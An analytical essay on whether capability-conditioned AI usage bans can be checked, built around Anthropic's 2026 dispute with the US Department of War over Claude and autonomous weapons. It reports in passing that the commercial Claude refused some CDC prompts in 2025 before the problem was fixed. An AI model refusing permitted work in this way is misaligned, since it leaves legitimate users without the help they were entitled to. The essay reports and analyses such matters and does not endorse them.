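# Usage restrictions tied to a capability threshold: what makes the threshold checkable

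## The dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons

A usage restriction is a rule by which an AI developer forbids others to use its model for a given purpose. The restriction is values-based if the developer considers the use wrong however well the model performs. If the developer instead thinks that present models perform too badly, the restriction is capability-conditioned, and it ought to end once models perform well enough. The level of capability at which it should end is its lifting threshold. A customer who wants the ban lifted, or a regulator who wants it kept, needs a way to check whether models have reached that threshold, preferably without relying on the developer's word.

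The leading case concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human taking part in the decision. He said frontier models, the most capable at the time, were not reliable enough. In response, the Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. By the end of September, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions on whether it could do so.

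### Policy, contract and software

A developer can restrict usage through a written policy that users accept, a contract with a particular customer, or the software itself. The contract can repeat the policy's general terms, relax them or add to them. The developer can build a restriction into the software by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running separate programs that detect and interrupt forbidden activity. Policies and contracts depend on the customer keeping a promise, while technical safeguards operate whether or not the customer agrees with them. These safeguards can also block requests that nobody meant to forbid.

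Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the protections around the commercial version of Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to avoid applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has far fewer protections. Its monitor assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Lin found that, for the Department's work, the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Department did with the model.

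Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington instead stressed, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin's record includes one such case from 2025, when the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic could not enforce the weapons ban on Claude Gov by technical means, but its training shapes how every Claude model responds to requests, and this influence became the government's main worry in court.

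### From first use to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had access to Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its terms for these customers, and by January 2026 they could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It kept two prohibitions throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Department seems not to have minded them much. While both were in force, its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

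The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

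Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, debated the matter by email and exchanged drafts of contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also raised the safety concern that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations.

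*The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes replies in which Michael called the limits "just not workable", said his world had no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He did not contest the engineering in those replies. Amodei objected that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

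Michael declared in the litigation that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict that chain beyond its usage policies, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military. If Michael's account is right, though, Anthropic would have decided whether to grant each exception, and he mentions no standard for those decisions.

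The US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 also strained relations. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the episode from the appeals court's opinion. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to this use of its technology.

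On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said the Department had many other vendors and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to take Claude without the restrictions.

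The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month, according to WFMD, that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Department objected to a supplier deciding whether such uses were allowed. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He argues that a mission-critical vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses, an argument that would apply equally if Claude were perfectly reliable.

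### The statement of 26 February

Amodei replied publicly a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave two different kinds of reason for keeping the exceptions. He wrote that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

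He rejected mass domestic surveillance, calling the use of AI for it "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. By this reasoning, the danger grows as models become more capable. The only possible hint of a condition for revisiting the ban is a change in legislation.

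His objection to fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, was about timing. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy, and granted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that the Department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on research to improve reliability.

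Amodei also argued that without proper oversight nobody can count on such weapons to exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day, and that they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". The ban could therefore still stand after a model became reliable enough, if nobody had built the guardrails.

He put no number on either condition, such as an error rate, and specified no task or circumstances in which Claude would have to achieve one. His mention of professional troops suggests a standard of comparison, but he did not write that matching them would be enough. He did not list the guardrails, name a test, or say who would run it and announce the result. This was a short public statement, written against a deadline to explain a refusal, and the private correspondence may have gone further. Lin mentions that the email of 15 January explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails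 in detail, though her summary of it includes no level of performance at which they would lapse.

### The designation and the two courts

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying he thought they were "very close."

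In procurement law, a supply chain risk is roughly the danger that someone will tamper with a product the government depends on. Hegseth invoked two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts.

One of them, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged that designation in court in California. Judge Lin temporarily blocked it on 26 March, and on 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation went beyond the statute and was arbitrary.

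Much of Lin's reasoning rests on how the Department gets its models. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before approving it, comparing its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. Lin also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. According to news reports in the case record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April. She left the Department free to buy AI elsewhere.

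The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a wider definition, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government.

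Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's assurance that it had no remote kill switch did not persuade them, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Department, in words that Bot Mutiny quotes, cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas had pressed the point at oral argument in May, telling Anthropic's lawyer that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Both sides rely on the fact that models change. Amodei could present the weapons ban as temporary because models improve, and the court thought the Department could reasonably decline to depend on Anthropic, since it trains each new model.

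Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" and at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic and dislikes the ruling, but its account of the dissent matches Bot Mutiny's. Both say she read the statute as not covering a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly says she found that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

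The two judgments conflict more on the facts than on the law. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the Department had excluded it for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential. If the majority is right, the government can exclude a developer for refusing to drop a usage restriction, whether the restriction rests on values or on reliability. Neither ruling required the court to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon, and neither court did so.

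The designation under the 2018 law therefore stands, while the one under section 3252 does not. In early September, after Lin's ruling and before the appeals court's, Michael still maintained that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

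## "Not yet" and "not ever": two grounds for a restriction

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* found it odd that one of Anthropic's red lines was a moral conviction while the other was "not wrong but early". The commenter took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would happily power weapons with no human in the loop once its models were reliable enough, and worried that some employees and supporters had missed this. Amodei's other writing makes that inference doubtful, but the commenter was right that the two restrictions differ.

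Under a capability-conditioned restriction, nobody may use the model for U until its capability C reaches level T. In the weapons ban, U is running a fully autonomous weapon, C is reliability at that task, and T is the required level of reliability, for which Amodei gave no figure. A values-based restriction prohibits U regardless of the model's capability. The developer may still lift it after a change of mind or ownership, but no measurement of the model is a reason to do so.

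The word "until" commits a developer to keeping the ban while C is below T and to lifting it when C reaches T. A developer can make the first commitment without the second. Saying that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons makes reliability necessary for permission, but leaves open whether it would be sufficient. If that is all Anthropic meant, Claude could pass a test agreed with the Department and the Department would still have no claim to the use, because Anthropic would not have promised to lift the ban at that threshold.

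Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose rules for service robots that include some limits a robot's record can lift and others it cannot. Under the scheme, which comes from the robotics company Wybe Labs, a robot starts with provisional permission for one class of task at one site, such as delivering meals in a care home. To earn full permission, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours there and need staff intervention no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours, which is once in 400 hours. It must also have followed its fallback routine in at least 98 per cent of cases and have no unresolved injury or near miss. Eide and Holt present these figures as proposals that experience should revise, but a care home could tell from its logs whether a robot had met them. The scheme offers no route to full permission for clinical procedures. However good its record, the robot is at most an instrument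 of the authorised staff, under continuous supervision, and the act remains theirs.

### Thresholds that add restrictions

AI developers' best-known thresholds work in the opposite direction. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a kind of promise he had helped develop the year before. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or even development until those safeguards are ready. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. It is a danger threshold, a point at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.

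His worked example is a model whose advice could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only where determined users reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

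Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, had this structure when Karnofsky described it. It set out "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with each level requiring stricter measures than the one below. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes what happened when the company neared one of the thresholds. By mid-2025 its measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a user's likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 protections and added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks outputs about such weapons. On some models the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Claude's constitution, the document of values that guides its training, also flatly prohibits help with producing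 biological weapons, and this rule has no threshold.

A model can cross a lifting threshold and a danger threshold at the same time. Better perception and planning bring it closer to running a weapon well and increase the harm it could do in the wrong hands. Eide and Holt therefore argue that a deployer who asks for more autonomy should have to produce more evidence, since a robot that works unobserved can keep making errors of judgement for a long time.

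The two thresholds also call for different tests. A danger threshold concerns the most a model can do, so Karnofsky wants skilled testers who try hard to get the best performance out of it. He notes that most tests are easier than the real task, so a poor score is good evidence that the danger is still remote. He adds that a developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model comes near the tripwire. A lifting threshold concerns how badly a model may do in ordinary use or under attack. A tester who gets the model's best performance learns little about that, and passing a task easier than war doesn't show that the model would perform well in war. The buffer also has to lie on the other side of the threshold, so that the ban ends only once a model is well past it. A model that produces a workable pathogen design once in twenty attempts may well have crossed a danger threshold, but one that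 identifies targets correctly nineteen times in twenty would still be dangerous in charge of a weapon.

Karnofsky saw a political advantage in if-then commitments, because people who expect a dangerous capability next year can sign the same one as people who never expect it. A lifting threshold could offer the Department and Anthropic a similar bargain if they disagreed only about how soon Claude will be good enough. Amodei describes a drawback in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on Anthropic's experience with its own policy. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, the ones that matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. If the parties fixed a lifting threshold years ahead, it could likewise measure the wrong thing.

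### Waiting for a law, or for safeguards

The laws Amodei calls for in his essays would restrict AI surveillance, so his complaint that the law had not caught up with it does not seem to be a condition for lifting that ban. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he supposes that the US government could record every conversation held in public without breaching the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sifted the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support civil liberties legislation against this, or even a constitutional amendment. In his later essay he asks for a law to stop the government buying and analysing Americans' data in bulk.

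All these laws would forbid the surveillance, so if Congress passed them, a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would no longer allow it. Anthropic could then drop its own prohibition without giving the Department any more freedom than before. The company is therefore waiting for Congress to take over the ban. Claude's test scores have no bearing on whether that has happened, which anyone can check by reading the statutes.

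With the guardrails that Amodei found missing from autonomous weapons, the Department would have permission it now lacks, but many of those guardrails would be outside the model. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes, for example, that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A legal review panel or the judiciary might hold an "off switch", and developers might also train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it. An inspector could check whether a court has a working off switch without testing Claude. But recognising legitimate authority is a capability, so somebody would have to decide how well a weapon must do it.

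Eide and Holt distinguish a system's capability from permission to use it, which depends on the site, the people there and the arrangements for oversight. Under their rules, the same robot with the same scores may work alone in a warehouse but not in a care home. Amodei named both reliability and guardrails in the same statement, and someone could supply both. That counts against a suspicion the Department might have, that a developer which asks first for reliability and then for guardrails will always find something else to ask for.

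### A weapon that errs less than any soldier

Suppose engineers build a fully autonomous weapon that, wherever a commander might send it, attacks people protected by the law of war less often than the most careful soldier would. Suppose too that everyone accepts the test results. Anyone who still wants to ban the weapon must object to something other than its reliability, so no reliability threshold for lifting the ban would satisfy them.

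The roboticist Ronald Arkin would probably permit it, at least for some missions. He compares robots with human soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* gives his reasons for thinking robots could do better. They can take risks to spare noncombatants that some soldiers find hard to take. They can be built without anger or frustration, they can combine more information before firing than a person could in the same time, and they might report violations by the troops around them. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, concludes that robots which outperformed humans, "even if still imperfect", could reduce noncombatant casualties. If the moral objection to a weapon is only that it kills the wrong people, then keeping a better one out of service means more innocent people die, and defenders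 of a ban have to justify those deaths.

Arkin (2014) left open whether robots could obey humanitarian law as well as soldiers do, but he thought they would not need a human being's full moral faculties to do so. In a later exchange, he recommended robots only for high-intensity wars between states and for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone. In those settings, a robot would need only "bounded morality", the ability to keep to moral standards in the situations its designers built it for. On this view, the weapon could become acceptable for one mission years before it was acceptable for another.

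Someone who cares only about casualties can still reject Arkin's conclusion. If a weapon halves wrongful deaths per strike, but is so cheap and safe for its owner that commanders order three times as many strikes, wrongful deaths rise by half. In his comparison, Arkin also assumes that a soldier would otherwise have carried out the attack, but perhaps nobody would have.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would reject the weapon no matter how few people it killed by mistake. In "Killer Robots" (2007), he argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers cannot be, because an autonomous system may make choices that they could neither control nor predict. The commander cannot be, because the commander does not choose the targets. The machine cannot be, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child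 soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their officers' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do.

His later article *Robots and Respect* clarifies which machines he means. He sets aside automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and concentrates on systems so complex that people may have to guess at the "reasons" for their actions. His central example is a weapon whose behaviour comes from machine learning or genetic algorithms. A weapon run by Claude would clearly be such a system.

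Some of Anthropic's supporters in court share this objection. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) quotes Joseph Vukov, a philosopher and one of the four main writers of a brief by Catholic thinkers, asking "whom do you blame?" when no human took part in a weapon's bad decision. Amodei had not given this reason in his statement. If Claude became reliable enough and Anthropic lifted its ban, Vukov's objection would still apply, and the company's former allies might oppose it.

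A defender of the weapon can answer that officers already accept responsibility for artillery shells that may land in the wrong place, and an officer who deployed the perfect weapon would at least know its error rate. Sparrow considered the artillery comparison and replied that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer for what it does. But a state could make the officer legally responsible, and officers who thought this unfair could decline to give the order. I think the numbers are a more serious problem for Sparrow.

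His argument implies that a battlefield with more wrongful deaths, each with someone to blame, is better than one with fewer deaths and nobody to blame. Someone who shares his view has to say that accountability is worth the extra deaths, perhaps because armies that cannot assign blame will eventually stop obeying the rules of war.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, but most of its objections would not apply to the perfect weapon in the thought experiment. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that the weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and would miss the subtle clues by which people signal their intentions, but the perfect weapon has neither fault. The organisation also fears that biased algorithms would disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities.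 This could happen even with a weapon whose average performance was excellent, so a careful threshold would have to hold for each group separately. Even the organisation's objection about accountability differs from Sparrow's. It attributes the difficulty of holding operators and developers to account to the "opacity and unpredictability" of the systems, and engineers might reduce both.

Better engineering cannot answer an objection based on dignity. Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. A soldier who decides to shoot has at least faced the fact that the target is a person, which a machine cannot do. One reply is that a shell or a cruise missile cannot do it either, and few people think artillery is wrong in itself. Sparrow accepts part of this reply, granting that if the robot is only a tool soldiers use to kill, what counts as respect is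 largely a matter of convention. He thinks the convention is still strong enough to justify a prohibition.

Amodei's answer is harder to classify. In January 2026, a month before the ultimatum, *The Adolescence of Technology* drew "bright red lines" against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He described fully autonomous weapons as a harder case, because democracies have legitimate uses for them. His main fear was that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Rulers who want to use force have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people refuse unlawful orders. With a drone army, one person or a handful could use force without that cooperation. More reliable drones would increase the danger, since drones that often failed would be of little use in a coup. As with a danger threshold, he expects that more powerful AI may need more direct oversight, perhaps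 by branches of government other than the executive.

Amodei would still allow the perfect weapon against foreign enemies, under proper safeguards. In his later essay, he wrote that there is "no justification for their use against Americans" and proposed banning them in domestic law enforcement. So he says "not yet" to using the weapon against foreign enemies and "not ever" to using it against Americans. The commenter who expected Anthropic to power it as soon as it was reliable left out both the oversight and the domestic ban.

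A sceptic might doubt that soldiers' consciences are much of a check, since troops have carried out many unlawful orders. A machine that a court could switch off might restrain a ruler better. Amodei partly accepts this in his proposals, but they raise the problem of who defines a legitimate order. If the developer defines it through training, the military receives a weapon with its supplier's judgement built in. A D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department could refuse to depend on a supplier for much the same reason.

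Others would still have objections even if autonomous weapons worked perfectly. The Department would still object to a supplier's veto. Four rights organisations filed a brief in support of neither side. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's red line overlooks the danger to civilians from the military's semi-autonomous use of Claude. A better autonomous weapon would not reduce that danger.

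### Mixed grounds in the court record

Anthropic mixed the two grounds in the California case. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, declared that the company considered Claude unsafe for both uses on the basis of its training and testing. This made surveillance a question of reliability too, since accidental over-collection might break privacy law. But he also declared that dropping the two limits would undercut Anthropic's "core identity", which fits poorly with a limit that will lapse when the next model scores better.

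The complaint also mixes the two grounds. Common Dreams quotes a passage in which Anthropic traces both restrictions to Claude's "risks and limitations", such as its capacity to make mistakes and its "unprecedented ability" to automate the analysis of data about citizens. Anthropic was objecting in a single sentence that Claude is both too weak and too powerful. Progress weakens the first objection and strengthens the second. A model that never strayed beyond its instructions would remove Kaplan's worry about accidental collection, but it would also be a better tool for the surveillance that Amodei called incompatible with democratic values.

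In the same passage, Anthropic stated that it "has never tested Claude for those uses". This is consistent with Kaplan's declaration, because a company can learn from ordinary testing that its model makes mistakes and reasonably infer that it would also make them in war. That inference may well have been right, but it produced no score that the Department could dispute or that a later model could beat.

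The exceptions by telephone that Michael says Anthropic proposed are also hard to reconcile with either ground alone. A phone call would not make a use acceptable if it is wrong in itself, nor would it make Claude reliable. Claude might still perform well enough in particular circumstances, but Anthropic could not have known which ones without tests it had not run.

An outsider can check a mixed restriction only in parts. The weapons ban might stand because Claude's reliability is below T, because the guardrails are missing, or because the use is wrong in itself. Any one of these reasons is enough to keep the ban in place. A test could show whether the first still applies and an inspection could do the same for the second, but neither could settle the third. If Anthropic kept the ban after Claude had passed the test, the Department could not tell whether Anthropic was inventing a new excuse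 or relying on a reason it had held all along.

The Department could tell whether the restriction meant "not yet" or "not ever" if Anthropic had said in advance whether it would lift the ban once Claude reached a stated level and stated guardrails existed. If the answer were yes, an outsider could check every remaining condition. A no would mean the restriction was based on values, and the Department would know that testing could never end it. In his essays, Amodei comes close to saying yes for foreign wars and clearly says no for use at home, but he has not stated the level Claude would have to reach.

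Choosing T is partly a moral decision, because it determines how many wrongful deaths people will tolerate from a machine. Arkin would base it on the record of human soldiers. Someone who thinks it is worse for a machine to kill a civilian than for a soldier to would demand fewer deaths, and no experiment can settle who is right. But once they agree on a figure, whether Claude has reached it is a question of fact.

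## What a threshold must specify before it can be checked

Suppose Anthropic and the Department of War agreed that Claude could run an autonomous weapon once it made no more than one mistake in a thousand. Even if both reported their results honestly, they could still disagree about whether Claude had met that threshold. Anthropic might count every misjudged target as a mistake, while the Department might count only those the weapon fired at. The Department might also have run its tests in an empty desert, on a model that Anthropic had since replaced.

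To be checkable, a threshold must specify ten things before the test: the exact system and version, the task, the operating conditions, the measure, the baseline for comparison, the level to be reached, the confidence required, who runs the test, what follows from a pass, and when the result expires.

### The model and the weapon around it

Claude is a family of models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, the company released two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in February 2026 alone. Claude Gov is less prone than other Claude models to refuse military requests.

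Test results for one version do not automatically hold for the next. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static. It cannot change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, but has to replace it with a newly trained model. The new model may do better on average and still fail at something its predecessor did well. If the old model passed, the tester has some reason to expect the new one to pass, but still has to check.

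Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, had warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. If deployed models are static, a version already in service cannot drift this way, and the Department could keep using the version that passed while testers examined its successor. It would be using an older model in the meantime, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department cannot stay with old models for long.

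A static model can still be inconsistent. Claude samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce two different responses, as Anthropic told the court. Identifying a tank correctly once shows only that Claude can do it, so repeated trials are needed to measure how often it will.

The parties also have to say which part of the weapon Claude would run. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) report that Ukraine's military makes large-scale use of small AI models with millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smallest large language models are about a thousand times larger. In a weapon "powered" by Claude, a small model like these might recognise vehicles in the camera image while Claude decided which to attack, or Claude might only plan the route.

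Suppose the sensors deliver a usable picture in 99 per cent of encounters, the small model labels it correctly in 98 per cent, and Claude then decides correctly in 99.9 per cent. If the failures are independent and any one of them makes the outcome wrong, the weapon acts correctly in about 96.9 per cent of encounters (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999). If Claude made no errors, that would rise only to 97.0 per cent. Other parts can also make up for Claude's errors, as when a simple program blocks all fire outside a marked area. A score for Claude alone is therefore a poor measure of the weapon's reliability, and the threshold should apply to the whole assembly, including the people who set its missions.

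Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point more broadly in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They argue that a criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another, and that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system.

### From the task to the expiry date

"Selecting and engaging targets" covers both a gun that shoots at tanks in open country and a drone that hunts one man through a city. A model could be excellent at the first task and useless at the second, so the parties need to specify which task the threshold applies to.

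A threshold must specify the operating conditions because AI systems can fail abruptly in unfamiliar surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Training on more kinds of terrain may not prevent such failures. If engineers test a weapon only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even if its training included tropical scenes.

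Conventional software has the same weakness. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up sideways speed faster, and one number grew too large for the memory the program had reserved for it.

The parties must count missed targets as well as wrongful attacks, because a weapon that never fired would have a perfect record of sparing civilians. They must also choose a denominator for the error rate, such as shots fired or civilians encountered. A cautious weapon that seldom fires looks worse when errors are measured per shot than per civilian encountered.

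The figure can be judged only against a comparator. One wrongful attack per thousand encounters would be an improvement if trained soldiers make three, but a serious failure if they make none. The level then sets how much better than the comparator the weapon must be, or how much worse it may be.

The parties also need to state how confident the tester must be, because a clean record over fifty trials may be luck. The required confidence determines how many trials the tester has to run. They need to name the tester because each side has an interest in the result. If they do not say what happens after a pass, the developer can accept the result and keep the ban.

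The test result needs an expiry date even though the model doesn't change, because the enemy adapts. Once the enemy changes its camouflage or mounts guns on civilian trucks, last year's score no longer measures how well the model performs in current conditions.

### "Not reliable enough", part by part

The dispute centres on Amodei's claim that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The table compares this claim with the ten parts, using the surrounding sentences in his 26 February statement as context.

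| Part | What the statement supplies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "Today, frontier AI systems": the leading models of February 2026, none of them named | Implied |
| Task | Selecting and engaging targets with no human in the loop, but no type of target or mission | Given, broadly |
| Operating conditions | Nothing | Missing |
| Measure | "Reliable", with a risk to "America's warfighters and civilians" as the harm to avoid | Implied |
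| Comparator | The judgement of "highly trained, professional troops" | Implied |
| Level | "Enough" | Missing |
| Confidence | Nothing | Missing |
| Tester | Nothing, though Anthropic offered joint research to improve reliability | Missing |
| What follows from a pass | The weapons "may prove critical", but no promise to allow them | Missing |
| Expiry | "Today" dates the claim, but there is no date for looking again | Missing |

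The word "today" in Amodei's statement was soon out of date, because Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks later. The statement doesn't show whether a model that new would still fall short. A later statement, which TechCentral.ie quotes, similarly refers to "today's frontier AI models" and "current models".

The implied measure is ambiguous because "civilians" in "America's warfighters and civilians" could mean American civilians or civilians anywhere. A weapon that rarely endangers its own side may kill many foreign bystanders, so the two readings could rank two weapons in opposite orders.

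The comparison with professional troops is less definite than it looks, because Amodei mentioned their judgement while arguing for oversight. A tester could give soldiers and a model the same images and count their mistakes, but that would not measure everything he meant by judgement.

In March, Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the company lacked confidence that Claude would function "reliably or safely" in lethal autonomous warfare, and that "at least at present" Claude could not do such tasks "responsibly" without human oversight. This added little precision, because none of the three standards has a unit. In *The Situation*, Benjamin Wittes (2026), who edits the legal publication Lawfare, supported the lawsuit but warned that the company would have to explain its position to the courts in much more detail. He thought the surveillance ban was the bigger problem, but he also wanted a clearer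 public definition of how much autonomy Anthropic would support, particularly in defensive weapons.

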